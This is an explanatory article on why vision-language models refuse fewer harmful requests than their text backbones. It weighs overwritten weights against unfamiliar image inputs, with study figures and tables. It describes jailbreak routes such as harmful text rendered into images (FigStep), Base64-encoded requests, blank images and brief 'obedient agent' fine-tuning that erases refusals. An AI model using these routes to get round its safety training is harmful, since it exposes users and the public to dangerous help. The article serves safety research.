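# Why multimodal models lose safety: overwritten weights or unfamiliar inputs

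## How a safety-trained language model is extended to images and speech

A multimodal language model accepts images, audio or video as well as text, and usually replies in text. Developers usually build one by taking an existing language model, called the backbone, and attaching parts that convert images or sound into a form it can process. By then the backbone has usually had safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions.

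The combined model often refuses fewer harmful requests than the backbone did. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes a drastic fall in safety, in which even a blank image can get a model to give a harmful answer to a prompt it would refuse as plain text. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that the average refusal rate of four open-source models on unsafe inputs fell by 31.61% when images were added to the text. Newer models vary a good deal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of ten vision-language models refused more than 90% of direct harmful requests, whatever image accompanied them.

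Why the loss happens is in dispute, and much of the dispute turns on which parts of the model the multimodal training altered.

### What safety training teaches the backbone

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the numbers inside those layers, which are called weights. Pretraining on large amounts of text teaches the model to continue text, including harmful text.

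Safety training adjusts the weights further. According to Yang and colleagues, it usually includes human judgements about which of two answers is better, reinforcement learning on those judgements, and red teaming, in which testers look for prompts that draw out harmful answers. After this training, a harmful request produces internal vectors that make a refusal the likely continuation. The change shows at the first word of the reply. Li and colleagues measure a model's tendency to refuse by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that open 17 stock refusals, such as "I cannot".

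The learned safety behaviour is stored in the same weights the model uses for everything else, so later training can disturb it. The examples that taught it were mostly text, since a text-only model can't receive photographs and doesn't need to learn how to treat them.

### How an image or a recording reaches the backbone

An encoder, a separate network trained beforehand on images or sound, first turns the raw input into a series of vectors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 family, describes an image encoder that divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and outputs a vector of 7,680 numbers for each. These vectors are the wrong length for the backbone, which also cannot interpret them, so a second module, the connector (also called a "projector" or "adapter"), converts them into vectors the backbone can use.

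Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the common design in three steps. The encoder E turns the image x into patch vectors, V = E(x). The connector P maps each of them to the length of the backbone's own token vectors, Z = P(V). The backbone f then computes the probability of an answer a to a question q from the joined sequence:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z ; emb(q)])

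Here emb(q) stands for the ordinary token vectors of the question. The backbone processes Z exactly as it would process words, but the vectors in Z may not be close to any word's vector. Lee and colleagues attached vision to GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion parameters. At the input, the average image vector and the average text vector were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction). The similarity rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77.

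Speech can be added in the same way. The Llama 3 speech module has an encoder with about a billion parameters and an adapter with about 100 million. It outputs one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound, so a ten-second recording becomes about 125 vectors, which go directly into the language model as tokens.

Images can also enter a language model through cross-attention, rather than as tokens in the prompt. Attention lets each position in a sequence gather information from others. The model compares a "query" from that position with a "key" at every other position, then uses the results to take a weighted mix of the "values" stored there. When image vectors sit in the prompt as tokens, the backbone's existing attention layers process them together with the text. In cross-attention, new layers take their queries from the text and their keys and values from the image, so the image never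 joins the token sequence. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 as models that use image tokens and Llama 3.2 as one that uses cross-attention. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, with Flamingo as the early example of cross-attention.

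### Four training arrangements

The simplest approach is to freeze the backbone and train only a connector. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) also froze the image encoder, partly to save computation and partly to counter "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Their connector, the Q-Former, is a small transformer with 188 million parameters and 32 learned query vectors. The queries use cross-attention to extract information from the encoder's output and compress it to 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, about a tenth as many numbers as the encoder produced. In the first stage of training, the Q-Former learned, without the language model, to match images with captions and to generate captions. In the second, a linear layer converted its 32 outputs to the backbone's vector length, the resulting vectors were placed before the text,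 and the system learned to produce the right text from them. The error signal passed back through the backbone without altering it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of such models, also reports that only the Q-Former and the projection layers train during the adaptation.

Text-only behaviour cannot change in a model of this kind, because without an image the original weights process the same tokens as before.

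Frozen backbones have become less common. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues say that most current vision-language models update the encoder and language model together. They also show that freezing the backbone still works at large scale. They added a connector of 50 million parameters to GLM-5.2 and kept all 743 billion backbone parameters fixed. The model scored 56.8% with the image on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, up from 42.3% without it.

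Gated cross-attention also freezes the backbone but puts new layers inside it. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, inserted blocks between the layers of a frozen language model, each made of a cross-attention layer and an ordinary dense layer. The output of each new layer F joins the text vectors y through a gate:

y + tanh(α) · F

Each layer learns its own α, which starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers contribute nothing at first, and the model's output equals that of the original language model. When the 3-billion-parameter version was trained, tanh(α) moved away from 0 quickly at every depth. When Alayrac and colleagues unfroze the language model in that version, its overall score on image and video tasks fell from 70.7 to 62.7, which they attributed to catastrophic forgetting. They did not test refusals.

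Flamingo's text-only behaviour could still differ from that of the original language model. With no image in the prompt, a text token has nothing to cross-attend to, but the dense layer in the same block takes only text vectors as input and could still change them once its gate has opened. Llama 3.2's vision models avoid this by skipping the whole block when there is no image. A repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files, recovers the text-only model from Llama 3.2 11B Vision by dropping the cross-attention layers. According to the repository, these layers take effect only when the user provides an image. Meta says in its release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), that it intentionally left the language-model parameters unchanged during adapter training to keep all text-only abilities intact, and it offers the vision models as drop-in replacements for the text models.

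Adding image input to Llama 3 took substantial training, even though the language model's weights were frozen. The new cross-attention layers added about 100 billion parameters to the largest model, which had 405 billion. Meta's engineers also kept training the image encoder. They first trained the adapter with the pretrained language model, then swapped in the weights of the instruction-tuned version and continued training with those weights frozen too.

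LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, does reach the backbone's own computation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and add a product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million numbers in W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model, much as in Flamingo. But BA lacks Flamingo's image-dependent gate and multiplies every input that reaches the matrix, including text, so text-only behaviour can change from the first update onwards.

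Training a small number of weights can still change a model's behaviour substantially. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on a range of language tasks, and as r grows, the range of changes LoRA can express approaches that of full fine-tuning. But a developer who merges BA into the weights for use can later subtract it to restore W₀ exactly.

Full fine-tuning trains all the backbone's weights, taking them from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ in the notation of Hu and colleagues, where ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has parameters. The usual example in research on multimodal safety is the open model LLaVA, which is trained in two stages. Yang and colleagues write the first as minimising −log P(caption | image vectors) over the connector's weights alone, with the encoder and backbone frozen. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, is supervised training on questions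 and answers about images. It minimises −log P(answer | instruction, image vectors), and the backbone's weights are trained. Yang and colleagues describe the encoder as training in this stage too, while Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) say in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* that current practice freezes it. The backbone changes in both accounts. The second-stage objective does not preserve refusals unless the training answers contain some, and text-only behaviour can change in any direction.

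| Arrangement | Example | What multimodal training changes | Can text-only behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, trained connector | BLIP-2 | The connector | No |
| Gated cross-attention | Flamingo, Llama 3.2 Vision | Inserted layers; in Llama also the image encoder | No, if the model skips the inserted layers when there is no image |
| LoRA | LLaVA-1.5-7B-LoRA | The connector and the small matrices A and B | Yes, until someone subtracts BA |
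| Full fine-tuning | LLaVA-1.5-7B | The connector and every backbone weight | Yes |

### Two candidate causes

Ye and colleagues name two weaknesses peculiar to vision-language models, and they correspond roughly to the two main explanations for lost refusals.

Weight forgetting is the loss of refusal behaviour caused by changes to the backbone's weights during later training. It cannot explain why a model refuses less if its backbone was frozen during that training.

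The other explanation is out-of-distribution input. Safety training taught the backbone to refuse in response to certain text, but an image or a recording produces internal vectors unlike those produced by the text used in training. The refusal is therefore never triggered, even though the mechanism for it is intact, and this can happen without any change to the weights. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes this as "mismatched generalization", a phrase it takes from Wei and colleagues, which means that safety training fails to extend to every domain in which the model has abilities, including new kinds of input.

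Overwritten weights and unfamiliar inputs can both explain the loss of safety in a single model. Multimodal training may also teach the model to answer whenever an image is present, a compliance habit that doesn't fit neatly under either explanation.

### Splitting the loss in two

Let R be the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Researchers can measure it on the original backbone with text, R(original weights, text), on the multimodal model with text only, R(new weights, text), and on the multimodal model with an image, R(new weights, image). The total loss is the first minus the last, and it splits at the middle value:

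Text-side loss = R(original weights, text) − R(new weights, text)

Image-side loss = R(new weights, text) − R(new weights, image)

Total loss = text-side loss + image-side loss

As a hypothetical example, suppose a backbone language model refuses 95% of harmful requests. The multimodal model built on it refuses 85% of the same requests as text alone, and 60% when an image comes with them. The refusal rate has fallen by 35 percentage points in total, of which 10 are lost with text alone and another 25 when an image is added. This breakdown holds whatever caused the drops.

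A loss of safety on text prompts is easier to interpret than a loss on images or speech. The backbone and the multimodal model are both tested on the same familiar text, so if the prompts match exactly, including the system prompt, a fall in safety must come from changed weights. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found that a system message telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to the text of the request, with no image present, raised its refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions by 10 points. The effect of giving the two models different system prompts could therefore be mistaken for a change in the weights.

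Text-side loss can't be measured for four of the ten models in the study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, because they were released as natively multimodal and have no separate text-only original for comparison. Where developers add new safety examples during multimodal training, the text-side loss may be negative, because the training both damages and repairs safety.

A fourth measurement, R(original weights, image), would help. Subtracting it from R(original weights, text) would give the effect of the image with the weights fixed, and comparing it with R(new weights, image) would give the effect of the weight change on requests that include an image. But the original backbone cannot take an image without a connector, and in a LoRA or fully fine-tuned model the connector finished training with weights that had already changed. One could restore the original weights and keep the connector, which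 with LoRA only requires subtracting the update. The connector would then no longer fit the backbone, and a drop in refusals might only reflect that mismatch.

Only a frozen backbone gives the fourth value properly. Its weights are the same as the original's, so the text-side loss is zero and any remaining loss is image-side. This is why measurements on frozen models matter so much in the dispute. LLaVA-style training reaches this state at the end of its first stage, when the connector is ready and the backbone is unchanged. But Yang and colleagues ran all their safety evaluations after the second stage, because models need instruction tuning before they respond meaningfully to prompts.

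Safety loss on images may come from changed weights as well as unfamiliar inputs, even when the model still refuses the same request in text, because the changed weights may act only when an image is present. Cross-attention layers are designed to work this way. They are inactive for text, but when the input includes an image, up to 100 billion trained parameters join the computation. A fully fine-tuned backbone could learn something similar without any special architecture, since nearly all its new training examples may contain an image. Training would then cause a large safety loss on images and close to zero loss on text.

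Freezing the backbone does not fully isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs, because the connector is still trained. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues first trained their connector on immediate answers, with an empty space where the model's reasoning would go, and the system stopped producing reasoning although no backbone weights had changed. Further training of the same connector, on mathematics problems shown as images, brought the reasoning back. If training 50 million parameters outside the backbone can switch off its reasoning, it could presumably weaken its refusals too. Llama 3.2's vision models have the opposite complication. Meta added safety data when it post-trained them, so they combine a frozen backbone with some safety training on images.

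### Refusal rate and attack success rate

Studies report safety either as a refusal rate or as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because many replies are not clearly a refusal or an answer. A model may describe the picture, change the subject, or agree to help but provide nothing useful.

Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label each response as refusal or compliance. They also used a keyword count based on 17 refusal phrases, but only as a first pass and quick indicator, because it misses refusals in unusual wording. Zhang and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts and counted an attack as successful when the trained classifier from the HarmBench test suite classified the response as harmful. Yang and colleagues report an "unsafe rate", the fraction of responses that another classifier, Beaver-Dam-7B,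 flags as harmful. If a model refuses 60 of 100 requests, answers 30 harmfully and gives 10 vague replies, a harm classifier would put its attack success rate at 30%, while counting everything short of a refusal would put it at 40%. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, though differences within one study that uses a single scoring method are more reliable.

Safety evaluations also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues added the same blank white image to every prompt in a set without changing the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign requests that sound dangerous rose from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 12% to 46%. Both models stayed at 2% on plainly neutral instructions. The blank image also reduced attack success on a matched harmful set by 5 to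 18 points, so it made these models stricter. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, three open-weight models showed no such rise in refusals, and the effect was reversed on two open checkpoints. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the model, so an average over several models could hide it completely.

### Three ways to put an image beside a harmful request

"With an image" covers at least three different experiments.

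In the first, the text contains the full harmful request, and the image is blank or unrelated. The image adds no information about the request, so this is the cleanest test of whether the mere presence of an image changes refusal. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured 90.7% refusal with text only, 85.2% with a blank image and 90.9% with an ordinary photograph. The blank image therefore lowered refusal by 5.5 points, while the photograph made almost no difference. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, the figures were 85.6%, 95.6% and 99.3%, so both images raised refusal.

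In the second, the text still contains the whole request, and the image shows something related to it. Yang and colleagues used 750 harmful prompts from the HADES benchmark, each paired with a picture from a Google search for its keyword. The image's content can now affect refusal, as well as its presence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 76.9% of the prompts when they came with a harmful picture, an image-side loss of 13.8 points. In about half of the cases that flipped from refusal to compliance, the model referred to the picture before complying. Li and colleagues suspect that the picture reframes the request.

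In the third, the image carries the harmful part and the text prompt is innocuous. An attacker may write the request as text in the image, as in the FigStep attack, or show a harmful activity and ask a neutral question about it. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested both, with a fixed prompt asking for detailed steps to perform the activity in the image. Across the ten models, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for harmful scenes and from 62% to 100% for images of harmful text. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the scenes and 89.2% of the text images. This is probably because a model that can read the text in an image recovers something close to the text it learned to refuse.

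In this third set-up, a model might also fail to refuse because it didn't understand the request in the picture. *MMAligner* checked the unsafe multimodal inputs that its models had failed to refuse, and in 83% to 98% of them the response did address the harmful intent, so misreading explains little of the drop there. The subtraction is still less exact than with a blank image, because the image version not only adds a picture to the text-only baseline but also removes the harmful words from the text.

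## The case that multimodal training overwrites safety

According to the forgetting view, training a backbone on images makes it worse at refusing harmful requests, even when every training example is harmless. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a safety audit of vision-language models, reports as one of the field's findings that visual instruction tuning weakens the safety a model inherits from its backbone.

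The idea comes from experiments on text. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's safety-trained chat model, on ordinary instruction data with safety-related examples removed. They gave the model 330 harmful instructions before and after this training, had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5, and counted only the 5s as harmful. One pass through Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 everyday instructions with answers, raised the share of harmful replies from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar set with about 15,000 examples, raised it from 0.6% to 12.1%.

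They also attached an image encoder to the same model and trained it on 80,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct, the data behind the LLaVA models. The harmful share rose from 0% to 18.8%. According to an appendix, the researchers gave the new model an image of random noise with every harmful instruction. The original model had no image input, so the 18.8-point increase mixes text-side and image-side loss and doesn't directly measure weight forgetting. The Alpaca and Dolly results are cleaner because the model received only text, with the same system prompt, before and after training. Those increases are nearly as large, so the noise image may not have added much, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

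### How harmless examples weaken refusal

Take a picture x of a bus, the question q "What colour is the bus?" and the answer a "The bus is red." Training on this example lowers the loss

L(θ) = −log p(a | x, q; θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. At each position the model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of token t is p_t − y_t, where p_t is the token's current probability and y_t is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes up the score of "The" and pushes down every other opening, including the "I" of "I cannot". For a question about a bus, refusal had almost no probability anyway, and its score barely moves. But the update changes weights that also process harmful requests, where a refusal ought to win.

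To see when this does damage, let S(θ) = −log p(refusal | harmful request; θ), which is low when the model refuses reliably. If g is the gradient of L and η is the learning rate, one training step changes S by roughly

S(θ − ηg) − S(θ) ≈ −η ∇S·g + ½ η² gᵀHg

H holds the second derivatives of S, which measure how sharply S curves in each direction. The first term raises S when g and ∇S point in opposing directions, so the same update that improves the answer about the bus weakens the refusal. Researchers call this gradient conflict. The second term can raise S even without gradient conflict. Thorough safety training should leave S near a minimum, where ∇S is close to zero and S either curves upwards or stays flat in every direction. Most changes to the weights then make refusal slightly less likely, and changes along a sharply curved direction make it much less likely.

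If the training data paired some harmful requests with refusals, S would be part of the training loss, and any rise in S would produce a gradient that counteracts it. Questions about buses produce no such gradient, so S can rise for thousands of steps while the training loss keeps falling. A developer watching only the training loss would see nothing wrong.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether the loss of safety requires gradient conflict. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient from openly harmful training data, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that matched least. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, rose from 6.2% before fine-tuning to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 66.7%. In this model, gradient conflict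 therefore worsens the loss of safety, but most of the loss happens without it.

A hundred examples is surprisingly few, but Guo and colleagues also trained more aggressively than usual, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 20. Training on 100 Alpaca examples also cut the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qi and colleagues had already found that these settings matter. When they trained on Alpaca with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128, 16.1% of their model's replies were harmful. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, the same data led to 46.4% harmful replies. This is consistent with much of the damage coming from how far and how erratically the weights move, rather than from what the examples teach.

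*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even if the first updates for image questions avoid the few directions in weight space that matter for refusal, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. Its main theoretical result is that the rise in safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time. The exponent makes sense if the drift accelerates, so that distance along the sensitive directions grows with the square of time, and the rise in safety loss grows with the square of that distance. Doubling the length of training would then multiply the rise by 16. This can describe at most an early phase of training, since Qi and colleagues measured 16.1% harmful replies after one pass through Alpaca, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five.

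### The same text, before and after visual training

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, directly measured the loss of safety on text prompts. They gave the same prompts to three language models and to the multimodal models built from them. In two pairs, they compared Vicuna, an open chat model, with LLaVA-1.5, which is fully fine-tuned from it. In the third, they compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with MiniGPT-v2, which adapts it with LoRA.

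They used two sets of prompts. AdvBench has 500 harmful instructions, which they gave both as written and with an added demand to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's". XSTest has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. They counted a reply as an answer unless it contained one of a list of refusal phrases. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model answered.

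| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with added demand | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.50 | 74.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.50 | 91.20 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.50 | 75.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.00 | 85.20 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.00 | 7.50 | 3.00 | 68.40 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.04 | 22.50 | 16.50 | 88.80 |

Every multimodal model that Zong and colleagues tested answered more harmful requests than its backbone language model. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 34 more of the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest, an increase of 17 percentage points. They used each model's default system prompt where it had one, so if the defaults for MiniGPT-v2 and Llama-2-7B-Chat differed, some of the gap between those two may come from the prompts rather than the weights.

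The last two columns suggest that the multimodal models separate safe from unsafe questions about as well as their backbones did, but are more likely to answer both kinds. Vicuna-7B answered 74.0% of the safe questions and 9.5% of the unsafe ones, a gap of 64.5 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered far more of both, with a gap of 64.7 points. In the other two pairs the gap widened. Part of the change is therefore an improvement for users who want help with harmless questions.

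Counting refusal phrases also makes some of the losses look larger. When Zong and colleagues rescored the replies with Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, LLaVA-1.5-7B still gave more harmful replies than its backbone, at 6.9% against 2.5% on AdvBench and 11.0% against 1.5% on unsafe XSTest questions. But the 13B model barely differed from its backbone on AdvBench (0.38% against 0.19%) and matched it on XSTest (1.0% for both). The researchers trusted the phrase count more, because Llama Guard had classified some plainly harmful replies as safe, including a fake product review.

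The 13B model does lose substantial safety by both scoring methods when the prompt demands an enthusiastic opening, with a drop of 24 points by refusal phrases and 17 by Llama Guard. *How Many Are in This Image?* (Tu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar loss. It used 100 harmful text requests to compare four backbones with the LLaVA models built on them. On plain requests, the average attack success rate was 1.3% for the backbones and 6.8% for the LLaVA models. Most of that increase came from one pair, which went from 2% to 20%, and two pairs didn't change. When the researchers added adversarial text tailored to each model using its weights, the averages were 77.5% and 94.8%. The Llama-2 pair's rate on plain requests was 0% both before and after visual training, but its rate under the tailored attack went from 23% to 86%.

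Tests that use plain requests can therefore miss a lot of damage. A backbone may refuse bomb-making questions by such a wide margin that training can remove most of that margin before the first word of the reply changes. A small drop in safety on text-only AdvBench prompts is weak evidence that training left the weights behind refusal intact.

### Harmful examples in the training data

Language models wrote much of the data for visual instruction tuning, and some of what they wrote was harmful. This may be a more ordinary cause of some of the safety loss. Zong and colleagues ran Llama Guard over the LLaVA-1.5 training data, which flagged 247 samples, well under 0.1% of the total. The flagged samples included explicit sexual material, insults aimed at religions, references to drug abuse and prompts written to defeat safety training. The true number of harmful samples is probably higher, since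 the classifier misses some.

The researchers removed the 247 samples and trained the models again. With full fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer rate on unsafe XSTest questions fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, still far above Vicuna's 9.5%. On AdvBench it fell from 6.45% to 5.77%, a difference of three or four prompts. The 13B model recovered more on XSTest, from 10.0% to 6.5%, with its backbone at 5.5%. (The LoRA versions had been less safe than the fully fine-tuned ones, and cleaning largely removed the difference.)

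Even this partial recovery depends on the scoring method. Under Llama Guard scoring, cleaning made the 7B model worse on AdvBench (from 6.9% to 9.4%) but better on XSTest (from 11.0% to 8.0%). Each figure comes from a single retraining, so differences of a few points could easily be noise. The cleaned 7B model remained less safe than its backbone on both tests under both scoring methods, which makes that result more reliable.

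Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered the data more thoroughly. They checked every question and answer in the LLaVA data with a later version of Llama Guard, checked every picture with a detector for explicit images, and dropped any example that failed either check. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the rest. Its attack success rate on text-only benchmarks rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, climbing as training progressed. This is the most striking evidence for weight forgetting in a multimodal model, because safety on text fell sharply even though the researchers had already removed the obviously harmful examples.

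Adversarial prompts account for most of that average. On WildJailbreak, which includes requests disguised to get past safety training, the rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On SorryBench it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%, a smaller but still serious loss. Refusals of XSTest's safe questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so this model, too, had become more likely to answer in general. It performed about as well as the backbone on tests of ordinary language ability, so training had not damaged the model across the board.

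### Erased, or present but no longer used?

A model could stop refusing harmful requests because multimodal training destroyed what it had learned about them, as "overwriting" suggests, or because that learning survives but no longer controls the reply. Retraining can help distinguish these possibilities. Restoring the refusals should take something like the original safety training if the learning was erased, but only a few examples if it survives.

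Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained it on ten short texts from Qi and colleagues that give the model a new identity as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and its safety score on AdvBench fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained the damaged model on ten harmful instructions paired with refusals written by the original model, and the score returned to about 99%. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, so ten could hardly have retaught the whole behaviour.

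However, ten refusals might teach a model to refuse everything, which would also score 99%. A separate experiment by Zheng and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then began training it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the original questions, and its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. The retraining had not included the tested answers, so the model must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting", because the knowledge remains but the model no longer applies it to the task.

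They found that changes in the bottom layers, which process the input first, caused much of the damage. Repeating the obedient-agent training with the three bottom layers frozen reduced the share of successful attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 99.8% to 79.6%, and freezing six reduced it to 1.15%. But freezing layers limits what a model can learn, and in the experiment with invented people it slowed learning of the new task. Some of the protection may therefore come from the model never fully taking on the obedient identity. The attack also differs greatly from visual instruction tuning, since it used ten texts, all designed to produce obedience, and no images.

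Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with harmless data. Training on 100 Alpaca examples broke refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough, even though the model's MMLU score had by then fallen to about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice test. Refusal was apparently easier to recover than the drop in MMLU would suggest.

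On harmful requests, the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers of the damaged model, but the scores of compliant tokens rose earlier and ended higher. Copying in the original model's final-layer activations restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal, so the researchers place the fault at the very end of the network. But the final layer's output almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the preference wherever the damage began. The result therefore doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues, who trace the damage they studied to the bottom layers.

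Changed weights can cause a loss of safety even if refusal is unused rather than erased. In all these text experiments, the prompts stayed the same and only the weights changed. But unfamiliar inputs would also leave a working refusal mechanism unused, so evidence that a multimodal model could still refuse does not favour the forgetting view over the rival explanation. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that internal directions learned from text can strengthen refusal of images and video, which is consistent with both views.

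### Small losses on text, large losses on images

The loss of safety on text requests is often far too small to explain how models respond to images. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 6.45% of AdvBench's plain text requests, but 90.4% of FigStep's pictures of written requests. For the 13B model, the figures were 2.12% and 92.9%. The two tests use different questions, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 80 points. *MMAligner*, which compared text and image prompts with the same meaning, also found that LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of the unsafe requests with images.

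Restoring safety on text doesn't close this gap. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only refusals, its attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 6.45% to zero, but its rate on FigStep only fell from 90.4% to 87.0%. Training on safety examples with images brought the FigStep rate to zero. If visual training had weakened a single refusal mechanism for both text and images, text-only training should have lowered the FigStep rate much more.

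Defenders of the forgetting view can reply that plain text requests understate the damage, as the adversarial tests show, and that changed weights may fail only when an image is present. There is also direct evidence that the training data affect behaviour on images. When Zong and colleagues removed the 247 flagged samples, the FigStep rate, as measured by Llama Guard, fell from 88.8% to 72.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 88.1% to 73.3% for the 13B model. Removing the samples did not make FigStep's images any closer to what the backbone saw in its original safety training, so the content of the later training must account for part of the failure, unless the drop is an accident of retraining. Most of the failure remains unexplained, however, because the rate stayed above 70%.

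Text-only tests can't explain the rest, because they never expose the model to an image. Lee, Kim and colleagues ran a more informative test. They repeated their visual training with layers 6 to 14 frozen, because earlier research had identified those layers as important for recognising harmful requests. This reduced the loss of safety more than freezing other layers did, but mainly on text benchmarks. Results on multimodal benchmarks improved only modestly. The researchers suggest that much of the original backbone's safety knowledge was about text, so preserving it does little for images.

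## The case that images fall outside what safety training covered

A model can keep everything it learned about refusing and still answer a harmful request if the request comes in a form its safety training never included. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, named this failure "mismatched generalization" and described it in text-only models. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of data than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that safety training doesn't cover. The paper's clearest example is Base64, a scheme that encodes ordinary text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow instructions in Base64, probably because they had seen it during pretraining. Their safety training is unlikely to have included harmful requests in that form, and the models answered requests in Base64 that they refused in plain English. Wei, Haghtalab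 and Steinhardt also warned that the problem could be worse in larger models, which have more abilities for safety training to cover.

Images fit this description even better than Base64 does, because a text-only backbone can't receive them during its safety training. Later visual training teaches the model to understand pictures well enough to answer questions about them, but it doesn't require a picture of a bomb to produce the same internal vectors as the word "bomb". Refusal therefore carries over to images only if they happen to activate what harmful text activates.

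If images fall outside what safety training covered, replacing an image with a text description of it should restore refusals, and even an image with no content should weaken them.

### The same request with five kinds of input

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested both predictions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V, all built on Vicuna. They gave each model the same harmful requests in five versions: with the original image, a blank image, the original image under heavy random noise, a written caption in place of the image, and no image or caption.

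The requests came from two sets. VLSafe has 1,110 malicious requests, each with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. The second set has 330 prompts from JailbreakLLMs, a collection drawn from Reddit, Discord and other sources, and the researchers paired each prompt with a related everyday photograph. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each reply as safe or unsafe, and the table gives the percentage classified as unsafe.

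| Model | Prompts | Request only | With caption | Original image | Blank image | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLSafe | 1.91 | 5.52 | 61.53 | 56.87 | 57.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLSafe | 0.68 | 1.25 | 31.80 | 38.51 | 32.88 |
| ShareGPT4V | VLSafe | 4.13 | 5.32 | 57.09 | 52.36 | 55.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailbreakLLMs | 12.73 | 4.85 | 21.52 | 23.94 | 25.76 |
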